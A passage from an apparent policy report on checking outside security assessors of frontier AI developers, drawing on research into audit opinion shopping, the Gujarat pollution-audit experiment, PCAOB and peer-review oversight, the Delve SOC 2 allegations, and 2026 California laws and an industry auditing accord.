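The hospital from the earlier example believed that 80% of developers were adequate. Out of 1,000 developers, nearly all of the 800 adequate ones would get a clean letter within four tries, but so would 118 of the 200 inadequate ones. A clean letter should therefore raise the hospital's confidence only to 800/918, or 87%, the same as a single letter from a lax assessor who passes 60% of inadequate developers.

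A developer with inadequate security that kept buying audits until it got a clean letter, up to a limit of four, would buy about three on average. Brundage and colleagues guessed that a moderately deep audit would cost $1 million or more, so three would cost at least $3 million. The months of disruption might deter a frontier developer more than the price.

Assessors' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because some flaws are harder to miss than others. Suppose half of inadequate developers have flaws so obvious that every assessor finds them, and each assessor passes the other half 40% of the time. The average pass rate is still 20%, but an inadequate developer that tries four assessors now gets a pass only 44% of the time. A developer might also fix its problems between tries, so the last letter could be right.

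Readers could correct for shopping if they knew about earlier attempts. If one assessor refused a clean opinion and the next gave one, the hospital's confidence should be only 33%, assuming the developer fixed nothing in between.

### Models of ratings shopping

Economists have studied the same problem in credit ratings, partly because agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2009 model by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, the issuer of a security can collect several ratings and publish only the best. Each agency is honest but makes random errors. The agencies nearly agree on simple securities, so the issuer gains little by shopping. As securities become more complex, the ratings differ more and the best one is further above the truth.

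For example, if the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of four ratings will be about 2 points too high on average, and if the standard deviation is 10 points, about 10 points too high. The security of model weights is complicated, so competent assessors would probably disagree quite often.

Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro published a model in 2012 in which rating agencies may inflate ratings on purpose. Issuers pay only for ratings they like, and some investors take ratings at face value. An agency weighs the fee against the damage to its reputation if the security fails. Agencies inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting, and competition can make this worse because an issuer offered a bad rating can go to another agency. In Lizzeri's model of certifiers, competition can instead lead to full disclosure, but buyers in that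 model draw the right conclusions from what they see.

*Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping*, a summary from the American Accounting Association, reports that a study of opinions on internal controls found more shopping when investors were enthusiastic, which fits the prediction about trusting investors. Reputation may also restrain security assessors less than rating agencies, because a theft of weights may never be discovered, whereas a bond default is widely noticed.

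### What happens when companies change auditors

Early research suggested that shopping didn't work. Chow and Rice (1982) studied a random sample of SEC-registered companies and found that they changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion. But the companies that switched didn't systematically move to auditors who had qualified fewer opinions. More limited evidence suggested that switching didn't get them more clean opinions either.

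*Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) tried a different test on British companies, because comparing opinions before and after a switch can be misleading. Suppose 100 companies with bad opinions dismiss their auditors and 70 of them get another bad opinion, the same rate as among companies with bad opinions that kept their auditors. Switching would appear to make no difference. But if the companies that switched were in worse shape, and 90 of them would have received another bad opinion from their old auditors, then switching saved 20 of them from a bad opinion.

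Lennox therefore used facts such as a company's finances and its previous audit opinion to estimate its chance of a bad opinion if it kept its auditor and its chance if it switched. He then tested whether companies tended to choose the option with the lower chance. By this definition, a company can also shop by keeping a lenient auditor. He found that British companies did shop successfully.

In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002), Lennox applied the test to 18,445 decisions by US companies to keep their auditors and 828 dismissals, from 1996 to 1998. He estimated that shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140. These tended to happen later in the year, when a company can better predict its current auditor's opinion. Audit committees were less likely to approve of them, and independent directors were more likely to leave committees that disapproved. Lennox couldn't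 tell whether managers had pushed these directors out or they had resigned in protest.

*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) applied the same approach to opinions on internal controls. These are closer to a security letter, because investors can't see the controls themselves. The study covered 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011, at companies that had been using one of the four largest audit firms. About 4% of the opinions were adverse, and companies dismissed their auditors about 3% of the time. The study found that companies would have received more adverse opinions if they had made the opposite choices about whether to dismiss their auditors.

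Shopping was most common where auditors competed closely for local clients. The evidence was weaker when the researchers left out companies that had moved to a firm outside the largest four. The 85 dismissals in the second half of the year also fitted the pattern better than the 237 in the first half. These results complicate the case for a large and varied pool of frontier AI assessors, which Brundage and colleagues want partly to bring in more expertise. A larger pool would also give a developer more chances to find a lenient assessor.

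DeFond and colleagues examined 1,809 auditor changes between 2004 and 2015 and counted how often companies voluntarily revised an accounting estimate in a way that raised profits. The chance of such a revision in a given year rose from 2.0% before a switch to about 4.5% after it. Revisions that lowered profits did not become more common, nor did those forced on the company by outside events such as a legal settlement. Companies that made profit-raising revisions after switching were also more likely to have to correct overstated profits later. DeFond and colleagues note that the new auditors may have been lenient, or may have known too little about their clients to object.

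Researchers disagree about whether companies shop for auditors to avoid going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. Newton and colleagues found no sign of this in the years they studied. But Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012, which concluded that these companies could find auditors less likely to issue such warnings. The American Accounting Association, apparently describing the same research, reports that an estimated 57% of the companies shopped. Of those, 16% received a going-concern warning, compared with 28% of the others.

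The 57% may be less alarming than it sounds. If the researchers counted a company as a shopper whenever it made the choice with the lower predicted risk, a company that chose by tossing a coin would count as a shopper half the time.

A client may also shop inside one audit firm, if it can get a different partner to sign. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies shopped successfully by changing firms but not by changing partners. They contrast this with a 2016 study by Chen and colleagues, who found successful shopping between partners in China. A notice that names only the assessor's firm would not reveal a change of partner.

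### Innocent reasons for switching

Lennox's estimate implies that 83% of the dismissals he studied were unrelated to shopping. An older study, *How Independent Are the Independent Auditors?*, found only 23 auditor changes among 600 companies from 1971 to 1973, most of them by growing companies leaving small audit firms. Newton and colleagues cite research by Ettredge and others showing that companies with adverse opinions on their controls were more likely to dismiss their auditors, but also more likely to choose better ones. Many of these companies presumably wanted to fix the problem or show that they had.

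A frontier developer could have equally good reasons to change assessors. Its assessor might have no specialist in the chips that run the models, or might be careless with confidential files. If readers treated every change as a bad sign, developers would be reluctant to replace incompetent assessors.

Statistical studies can't fully separate these motives. If a company improves its controls and hires a new auditor in the same year, and the model doesn't account for the improvement, the company may appear to have shopped successfully for a favourable auditor. An experiment avoids this problem by taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

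### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran such an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator.

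The scheme already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

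The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

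Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of their readings just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

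Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so choosing better firms can't explain the whole improvement. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

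About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

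Duflo and colleagues think this happened because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant slightly exceeded the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Accurate reports therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up. Honest letters about the security of model weights would have a similarly limited effect if customers, insurers and regulators ignored all but the worst results.

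Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. Because they tested its four parts together, they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The parts also depend on one another. Without the repeat visits, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still have gained business by being known as lenient.

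The repeat visits would be the hardest part to copy for security. A college can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the two readings. A second security team would have to repeat months of work on systems that engineers had since changed, and more people would know the developer's weaknesses. The team could instead repeat a few tests picked at random, such as requesting a decoy file with only one approval. It is also unclear how long the results would last, since two years may have been too short for the auditors and colleges to start colluding.

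### Making shopping visible

A listed US company that changes its financial auditor must announce it within four business days, under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K. The company must disclose whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor resigned, any unfavourable opinions from the last two years, and any disagreements with the auditor. The former auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with this account. If the company asked the new auditor beforehand what opinion it might give, the company may have to disclose that too. It must also disclose whether its audit committee approved the change, and Lennox used this information to identify the dismissals that directors had supported.

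The rule applies only to financial auditors. Anthropic, listed since November 2026, would have to announce replacing its financial auditor but could replace a security assessor without telling anyone. A similar notice for security assessors would cost little and need not help attackers. It could state that the two sides disagreed about whether an exception was material, without mentioning emergency accounts. But Lennox found shopping in the United States despite the disclosure rules, so notices alone would probably not stop it. They would also not cover a developer that cancelled its first audit before announcing that it had an assessor.

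A register of every engagement would include those that ended without an opinion. Before work began, the developer and the assessor would record the date, the version of the criteria and the general scope. They would add the outcome later. Brundage and colleagues similarly want assessors to set their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, and they suggest a public tracker that shows each company's lead auditor and recent conclusions. To reveal shopping, the tracker would also need to include engagements that ended without a published conclusion.

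A developer could evade the register by calling its first attempts "readiness reviews". Registering those too would be a mistake, because developers should be able to hire experts to find flaws without making it public. It might be better to bar a firm that has carried out an unregistered review from signing a letter for the same developer for two years afterwards. The developer could still get private advice, but it couldn't try out several assessors privately and then have the one that passed it sign the letter.

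The register would also tell thieves which assessors hold files worth stealing. One solution would be to publish the number of engagements and their outcomes but give the assessors' names only to a regulator.

### Who chooses the assessor and who pays

Regulators have often considered making companies rotate their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen supported the idea, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The PCAOB raised it again in 2011 and dropped it in 2013, after strong opposition from companies and politicians. A former chief executive of Deloitte, one of the four largest audit firms, warned that companies could disguise shopping for a favourable auditor as a compulsory rotation, according to Newton and colleagues.

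Rotation limits the future income an assessor can expect from one client. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports while plants still chose the next auditor. Each rotation would also give one more firm a detailed account of a frontier developer's defences.

If an outside body assigned the assessor, the developer would gain nothing by sounding out several firms and little by dismissing one. The body would also have to control the scope and criteria, or the developer could make those easier instead. If the body chose at random from the few qualified firms, it might pick one that lacked a necessary specialist or had a conflict of interest, so the developer would need a right to object for stated reasons. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they would with a frontier developer.

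An assigned assessor may still be lenient if the developer pays it and can reward it with other work. Brundage and colleagues therefore think a ban on fees that depend on the result is not enough, and that assessors should also avoid relying on any one client for a material share of their income. In other fields the threshold is typically 10% or 15%, but a specialist firm with only a handful of possible clients might be unable to stay below it.

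Evidence from credit ratings suggests that who pays for a rating affects the result. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront payment. A security assessor with the same terms would keep its fee if the developer cancelled, though it might still worry about losing next year's contract.

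Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They don't yet recommend one, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, but an insurer cares mainly about the losses its policy covers. If criminals used stolen weights to attack hospitals, much of the harm might fall on people the policy didn't protect. An insurer competing for a developer's business might even prefer a lenient assessor.

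Customers have a more direct interest in accuracy, but each would prefer the others to pay. A levy would solve that problem, as long as the developers didn't control the body that spent the money. A regulator's fund would be closest to the system in Gujarat, where the researchers raised the money themselves. The fund would have to set fees high enough to pay for the work, since under Gujarat's old system plants often paid less than the cost of measuring their pollution.

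## Who checks the assessors

A regulator that assigned assessors to frontier developers would first have to find out which assessors did good work. Careful and careless assessors both write in their letters that the controls met the criteria "in all material respects", so someone has to review the assessors' files to tell them apart. Three existing systems do this for accountants and certification bodies.

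| | PCAOB inspection | AICPA peer review | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work | Auditors of listed US companies and of brokers | CPA firms' other audit and assurance work, including SOC 2 | Bodies that issue ISO certificates |
| Who inspects | PCAOB staff | An accountant from another firm | A national accreditation body |
| What they open | Selected audit files and the firm's quality controls | The firm's quality controls and a sample of files | Procedures and client files; they also watch some audits |
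| What the public sees | Deficient audits, without clients' names; some criticism of quality controls | Some firms' grades | Who is accredited, and for which standards |
| Heaviest sanction | Fines and a ban on auditing listed companies | Expulsion, which can lead to discipline by the state | Loss of accreditation |

If a firm of security engineers signs its own kind of letter, without calling it a SOC 2 report or an accredited ISO certificate, it doesn't answer to any of the bodies that oversee SOC 2 auditors and ISO certifiers.

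### PCAOB inspections

Until 2002, accountants who audited listed US companies mainly checked one another. Now the PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. Its inspectors choose most audits for review because the audits look risky and some at random, and the firm has no say. They read the working papers, usually on the hardest parts of the audit, and question the people who wrote them.

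The main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed without enough evidence. By the PCAOB's count, it rose and then fell:

| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits without enough evidence | 29% | 34% | 40% | 46% | 39% |

The *Journal of Accountancy* reports another significant decrease in 2025. Inspection results for broker-dealer audits also improved, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Annual Report on Interim Inspections of Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026).

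The 39% figure isn't the share of listed companies with wrong accounts, because accounts can be right even when the auditor did too little to know it, and inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits. The trend is also hard to interpret, because a fall could mean better audits, less risky selections or gentler inspectors. Audit regulators worldwide haven't seen the same improvement. They found at least one problem in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, compared with 26% in 2022 and 47% in 2014, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

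There is better evidence that inspections change what auditors do. For years, some foreign governments kept PCAOB inspectors out, even though local auditors were signing opinions for companies listed in the United States. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with those in countries that let the inspectors in. Auditors who could expect an inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. He found no such differences before inspections began. Other changes over the same years in the countries that refused inspectors could explain the results, but the timing makes that less likely.

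A 2017 study by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox is closer to security because it concerns opinions on internal controls. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions. It issued more of them to companies whose accounts contained errors, so it wasn't simply becoming harsher with everyone. Audit fees also rose, presumably because the firms were doing more work.

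### Twelve months to fix a criticism

The PCAOB publishes its findings on individual audits without naming the audited companies. It also criticizes an audit firm's own quality controls, for example if partners don't supervise junior staff properly. By law, that criticism stays secret if the firm satisfies the PCAOB within 12 months that it has dealt with the problem. Otherwise the PCAOB publishes it.

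This gives firms a good reason to fix problems and lets inspectors be frank without ruining a firm's reputation over something it can fix. But investors rely on the firm for at least a year without knowing about the problem. Publication can also come very late. The PCAOB finished a report on Deloitte in May 2008 and released the secret part in October 2011.

The same deadline would suit criticism of the assessor, though applying it to a frontier developer's unfixed flaws would be dangerous. A criticism such as "the firm relied on logs without checking who could edit them" is useful to anyone choosing an assessor and reveals little about any one developer.

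### Stolen lists and copied papers

Inspections work only if the firm doesn't know which files the inspectors will open. In 2015, after poor inspection results, KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about planned inspections. Over the next two years, KPMG obtained more lists of planned inspections through people at the PCAOB. Senior staff then reviewed the audits on the lists and improved the working papers before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating in its internal training exams.

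PCAOB inspectors had reported deficiencies in the audits of BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado, but it kept its clients and took on more. In May 2024 the SEC found that the firm's staff had copied working papers from earlier jobs, changed the dates and passed them off as new, and had recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm's defective work had gone into more than 1,500 company filings over two and a half years. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accept permanent bans from SEC work, without admitting or denying the findings.

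Inspectors can therefore find bad work long before anyone stops it. The state boards that license accountants may also step in. *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies*, published by the boards' national association, NASBA, explains that misconduct in a PCAOB or SEC case can justify a state case too. But the state case usually starts after the first one, and clients need to know about bad work sooner.

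The PCAOB's position has weakened. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill, and Congress dropped it. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the SEC's request, and the SEC replaced most of the board early in 2026. The SEC also approves the PCAOB's budget and rules, so an administration could use the SEC to make inspections gentler without abolishing the PCAOB.

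### Peer review

The PCAOB doesn't inspect SOC 2 work, even at firms whose company audits it inspects every year. Peer reviewers check that work instead. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* traces the rule that only CPAs may sign SOC 2 reports to state law. New York, for example, won't renew a firm's registration for such work unless the firm has had a peer review.

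AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) describes how an accountant from another firm reviews an accounting firm every three years. The reviewer studies the firm's quality controls, interviews staff and opens a sample of files. The sample must include SOC 2 work if the firm does any, because the AICPA treats it as high-risk. The reviewer then grades the firm pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. The firm under review normally chooses and pays the reviewer, much as a developer chooses and pays its assessor.

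A pass means the firm's system gives reasonable assurance that its work meets professional standards. It doesn't establish that any particular SOC 2 report meets them, and the reviewer doesn't have to mention every bad file in the review report. A firm that works quickly could also sign hundreds of reports between reviews.

The grades vary widely by state. The New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) includes a draft annual report on the state's firms, most of which have their reviews run by Pennsylvania's society of accountants. Among firms that do audits or similar work, the share that failed or passed with deficiencies fell from 37% in 2022 to 20% in 2025. In Minnesota and North Dakota, where Minnesota's society runs the reviews, 3 of 44 firms passed with deficiencies in 2025 and none failed (MNCPA, 2026). If firms there had received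 these grades at New York's 20% rate, the chance of three or fewer would be about 2%. The difference may reflect better firms or more lenient reviewers.

New York's oversight committee has had trouble getting information about firms. The Pennsylvania society gives it only limited information, and the AICPA's database is sometimes late or wrong. The database listed firms expelled from the programme as merely "Not Enrolled", an error that took several months to correct. The AICPA also couldn't supply a full list of firms in the database for the committee to compare with its own register. The committee still referred 31 cases for discipline in 2025. It also followed 132 firms with poor grades, of which 84 completed their corrective work.

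### Accreditation

ISO certificates have a longer chain of checks. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, vouch for the certification bodies that issue them. The accreditation bodies also examine one another under an International Accreditation Forum agreement, so that a certificate from one country should be as good as one from another.

The accreditation body judges certification bodies against written standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to anyone who certifies management systems, and covers competence, impartiality and how to run an audit. It forbids a certification body from selling advice on the kind of system it certifies. ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds requirements for information security, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, does the same for AI.

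ISO/IEC 27006-1 also includes a method for calculating how many days an audit should take. It starts with the number of people working within the audit's scope and then adjusts for complexity. That is reasonable for most companies, but a frontier developer may have a few dozen people guarding files worth billions of dollars, so the starting figure would be low.

Accreditors visit the certification body's offices, read client files and accompany some of its auditors to a client. They see the audit itself, which a peer reviewer normally doesn't. But the auditors know they are being watched, and the accreditor's findings aren't public.

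Accreditation is also optional. Any firm can issue an unaccredited certificate that mentions ISO/IEC 27001, and a buyer who doesn't look for the accreditation body's name won't notice. Certification bodies also pay for their own accreditation. Each European Union country has a single accreditation body, but several compete in the United States, where a weak certification body might be able to look for a lenient one.

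### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous writer made accusations that bear on both SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates. They concern Delve, an American start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for these assessments and promises to make the preparation quick. The writer, DeepDelver (2026), claims in *Delve* to work for one of the start-up's customers and to have investigated with people at several others. The investigation began with a spreadsheet, allegedly left open to the public by Delve, that linked to customers' confidential reports.

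The best-known accusation against Delve is that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that all 259 Type 2 reports reportedly had the same auditor's conclusions, with the same word missing from one sentence. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve wrote these conclusions before the auditors had reviewed any evidence, and offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. Over six months, more than 99% of customers allegedly went to one of two audit firms, which signed whatever they received. DeepDelver says Delve's price for a SOC 2 fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during sales talks, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included.

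Delve denies the accusations. It says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors reach the conclusions, and that customers can choose their own auditors. It also says the evidence it allegedly faked was standard templates. Accorp, one of the two audit firms, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the business blog Development Corporate.

The identical text is weaker evidence than it sounds, because accountants use standard wording for clean opinions, and small software companies that rent the same cloud services will have similar controls. The shared errors suggest that the reports came from a common source, but Delve's explanation about templates would also account for that. The accusation about timing is more serious. If a conclusion about January to June existed in March, it couldn't have come from testing the whole period. Someone with authority would have to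 compare the reports with the auditors' dated working papers to settle whether this happened.

None of the three oversight systems uncovered the matter. The PCAOB has no authority over SOC 2. Accreditors deal only with ISO certificates, and only with bodies that have sought accreditation. A peer reviewer could have opened one of the SOC 2 files and found a plausible report, because copying shows only when someone compares two reports. Delve isn't an accounting firm, so none of the three could have inspected it.

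Some accountants already suspected that other firms were copying reports. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published the month before the accusations, Terry O'Brien of Schellman said you could compare any five reports from some firms and find only the client's logo changed. Schellman sells more thorough audits, so it has an interest in saying this. The article also described software vendors that send customers to networks of small accounting firms, some of which sign huge numbers of reports.

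The AICPA has since told peer reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's deadlines look unrealistic or it shows other warning signs, Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) suggests reviewers compare several reports, often about five, from different partners. Reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests don't meet professional standards.

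Suppose half of a firm's reports are copies of one template. A reviewer who opens five at random has an 81% chance of drawing at least two copies, compared with no chance if she opens only one. If a fifth of the reports are copies, her chance with five falls to 26%. If nearly all of them are copies, opening two will usually be enough.

The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of these reviews in June, and it has experts recheck some reviewers' conclusions. It has also considered a "SOC Quality Center" that would give participating firms a badge, though someone would also need to check that the badge is reliable. Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA more recently proposed changes to the Trust Services Criteria, with comments open until mid-January.

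The AICPA has posted a notice that it is looking into claims about a vendor it doesn't name. It promises to act against any members who broke professional standards and to help state boards deal with unlicensed firms. Analytics Drift, a news site, reported no formal regulatory action as of 4 April. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, had quietly dropped it. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which treats the accusations against Delve as proven, mentions a class action. The accusations were still unproven on 21 May, when *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) advised companies holding Delve-related reports to seek independent checks. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers.

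### California's two laws

A state agency may soon oversee the specialist security firms that assess frontier developers. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, and the Government Operations Agency will administer both. Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit. The table is based on the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

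| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A voluntary title, "independent verification organization" | A compulsory register of AI auditors |
| Deadline | Criteria for the title by 1 January 2028 | Register by 1 January 2029; no unregistered audits from that day |
| What an auditor must show | Expertise, sound methods and independence | Its services, standards, certifications and working procedure |
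| Reasons for removal | The agency must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, among others | Any violation of the law, after a warning and a chance to fix or contest it |

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls his bill, SB 813, the first law of its kind in the nation (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But Virginia had enacted a bill on independent verification organisations in April, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026).

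Both California laws deal with audits of controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This probably includes some audits of model-weight security, because California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. If so, a firm that checks whether a developer follows its framework would have to register, though a firm that checks the same controls against one of RAND's security levels at a customer's request might not.

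Registered auditors must be independent and may not audit their own work. They can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same systems at the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. This was an unfortunate cut, because the KPMG affair began with an inspector who went to work for KPMG. The legislature also dropped a ban on disclosing confidential information in most circumstances, so confidentiality depends largely on contracts.

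The auditor must give the developer a signed report stating the audit's scope, results, limitations and any important gaps in access. That would help an honest board, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so the public may learn only that the auditor is on the register. SB 813 requires designated organisations to send the agency and the legislature an annual report on their own methods and funding. They may redact it for security reasons if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. These rules don't cover their reports on developers.

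Neither law provides for routine inspections. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate an auditor after someone complains. Auditors can't punish employees who report them, which matters because outsiders would rarely see enough to complain. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's own rules. If the agency finds a violation by an accountant, it refers the case to the state accountancy board. If an accountant signed AI audits without doing the work, California would therefore rely partly on the same system that missed whatever happened at Delve.

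The January version of SB 813, described in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), would have set up a state commission for AI standards and safety. According to California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, the commission was to write a minimum standard and an advanced one, including criteria for security, which would have given assessors common criteria to apply. Under the final law, the agency instead writes criteria for choosing the assessors and considers the methods they propose.

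The register could be expensive for small firms. The state may set fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. *AB 1405* (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors split that cost equally, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year. The final version may cost less, and the legislature could pay for some of it.

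Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards more mandatory audits. OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They hope it would combine public authority with the speed of a private organisation. They also propose an accreditation programme with tiers and speciality endorsements, which the industry could start without waiting for a law. One endorsement might cover attacks through computer chips, for example, so that a developer couldn't mistakenly hire an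 accounting firm for that work. In the meantime, they would have AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public studies of audit quality.

The PCAOB has to sample from thousands of company audits. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a new body could inspect every audit, and nobody would gain from stealing a list of the audits it planned to inspect. It could also estimate how often assessors pass developers with inadequate security, which is what readers of a clean letter most need to know.

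But the small number of frontier developers makes secrecy harder. The PCAOB can describe a bad audit of "Issuer A" without most readers guessing the company. If an AI inspector wrote that an assessor had failed to test a weight-storage system at "Developer A", rivals and thieves would have only a few names to choose from. The inspector could wait until the developer had fixed any related weakness before publishing, or publish its findings on several audits together.

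The inspector would also need access to every assessor's files, which together would describe every frontier developer's defences. If it collected those files in one office, it would become the best single target for anyone trying to steal model weights, so its staff should read them at the developers' premises. These staff would need the same rare skills as the assessors and the developers' own security teams, and those employers could probably pay them more. A ban of a year or two on moving between the inspector and those employers would make hiring harder but might be worth it.

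Reading an assessor's files would not be enough to catch tests that it made up and described convincingly. The inspector would have to repeat a few tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The PCAOB inspects audit firms, not their clients, so a body modelled on it would also need the power to test a developer's systems.

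## What outside assessors of frontier AI developers may see and publish

No body has this power to inspect assessors yet, but six companies have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and an internal team to check those controls. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" should then assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of directors should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

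The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due a month later.

| Question | What the companies have agreed |
|---|---|
| Which criteria will the auditor use? | Minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
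| When must the audit be finished? | No date |
| Who receives the results? | A committee of directors, which each company aims to convene by 31 January |
| Will the public see an opinion? | No stated commitment |
| Does the audit cover the theft of model weights? | Not mentioned among the risks |
| What happens if a company misses a deadline? | No announced penalty |

The companies will therefore hire auditors before they have decided which standards the auditors will use. If each company writes its own standards, the auditors could end up testing a programme that the client defined, as PwC did at Facebook. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, which could eventually give the auditors common criteria.

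The auditor's task isn't clear either, because the sources describe different jobs. In Mascellino's account, the auditor assesses the controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) says the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. In the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm that monitors a model every day becomes part of the company's defences, so it would be awkward for the same firm to give an opinion on how well those defences work.

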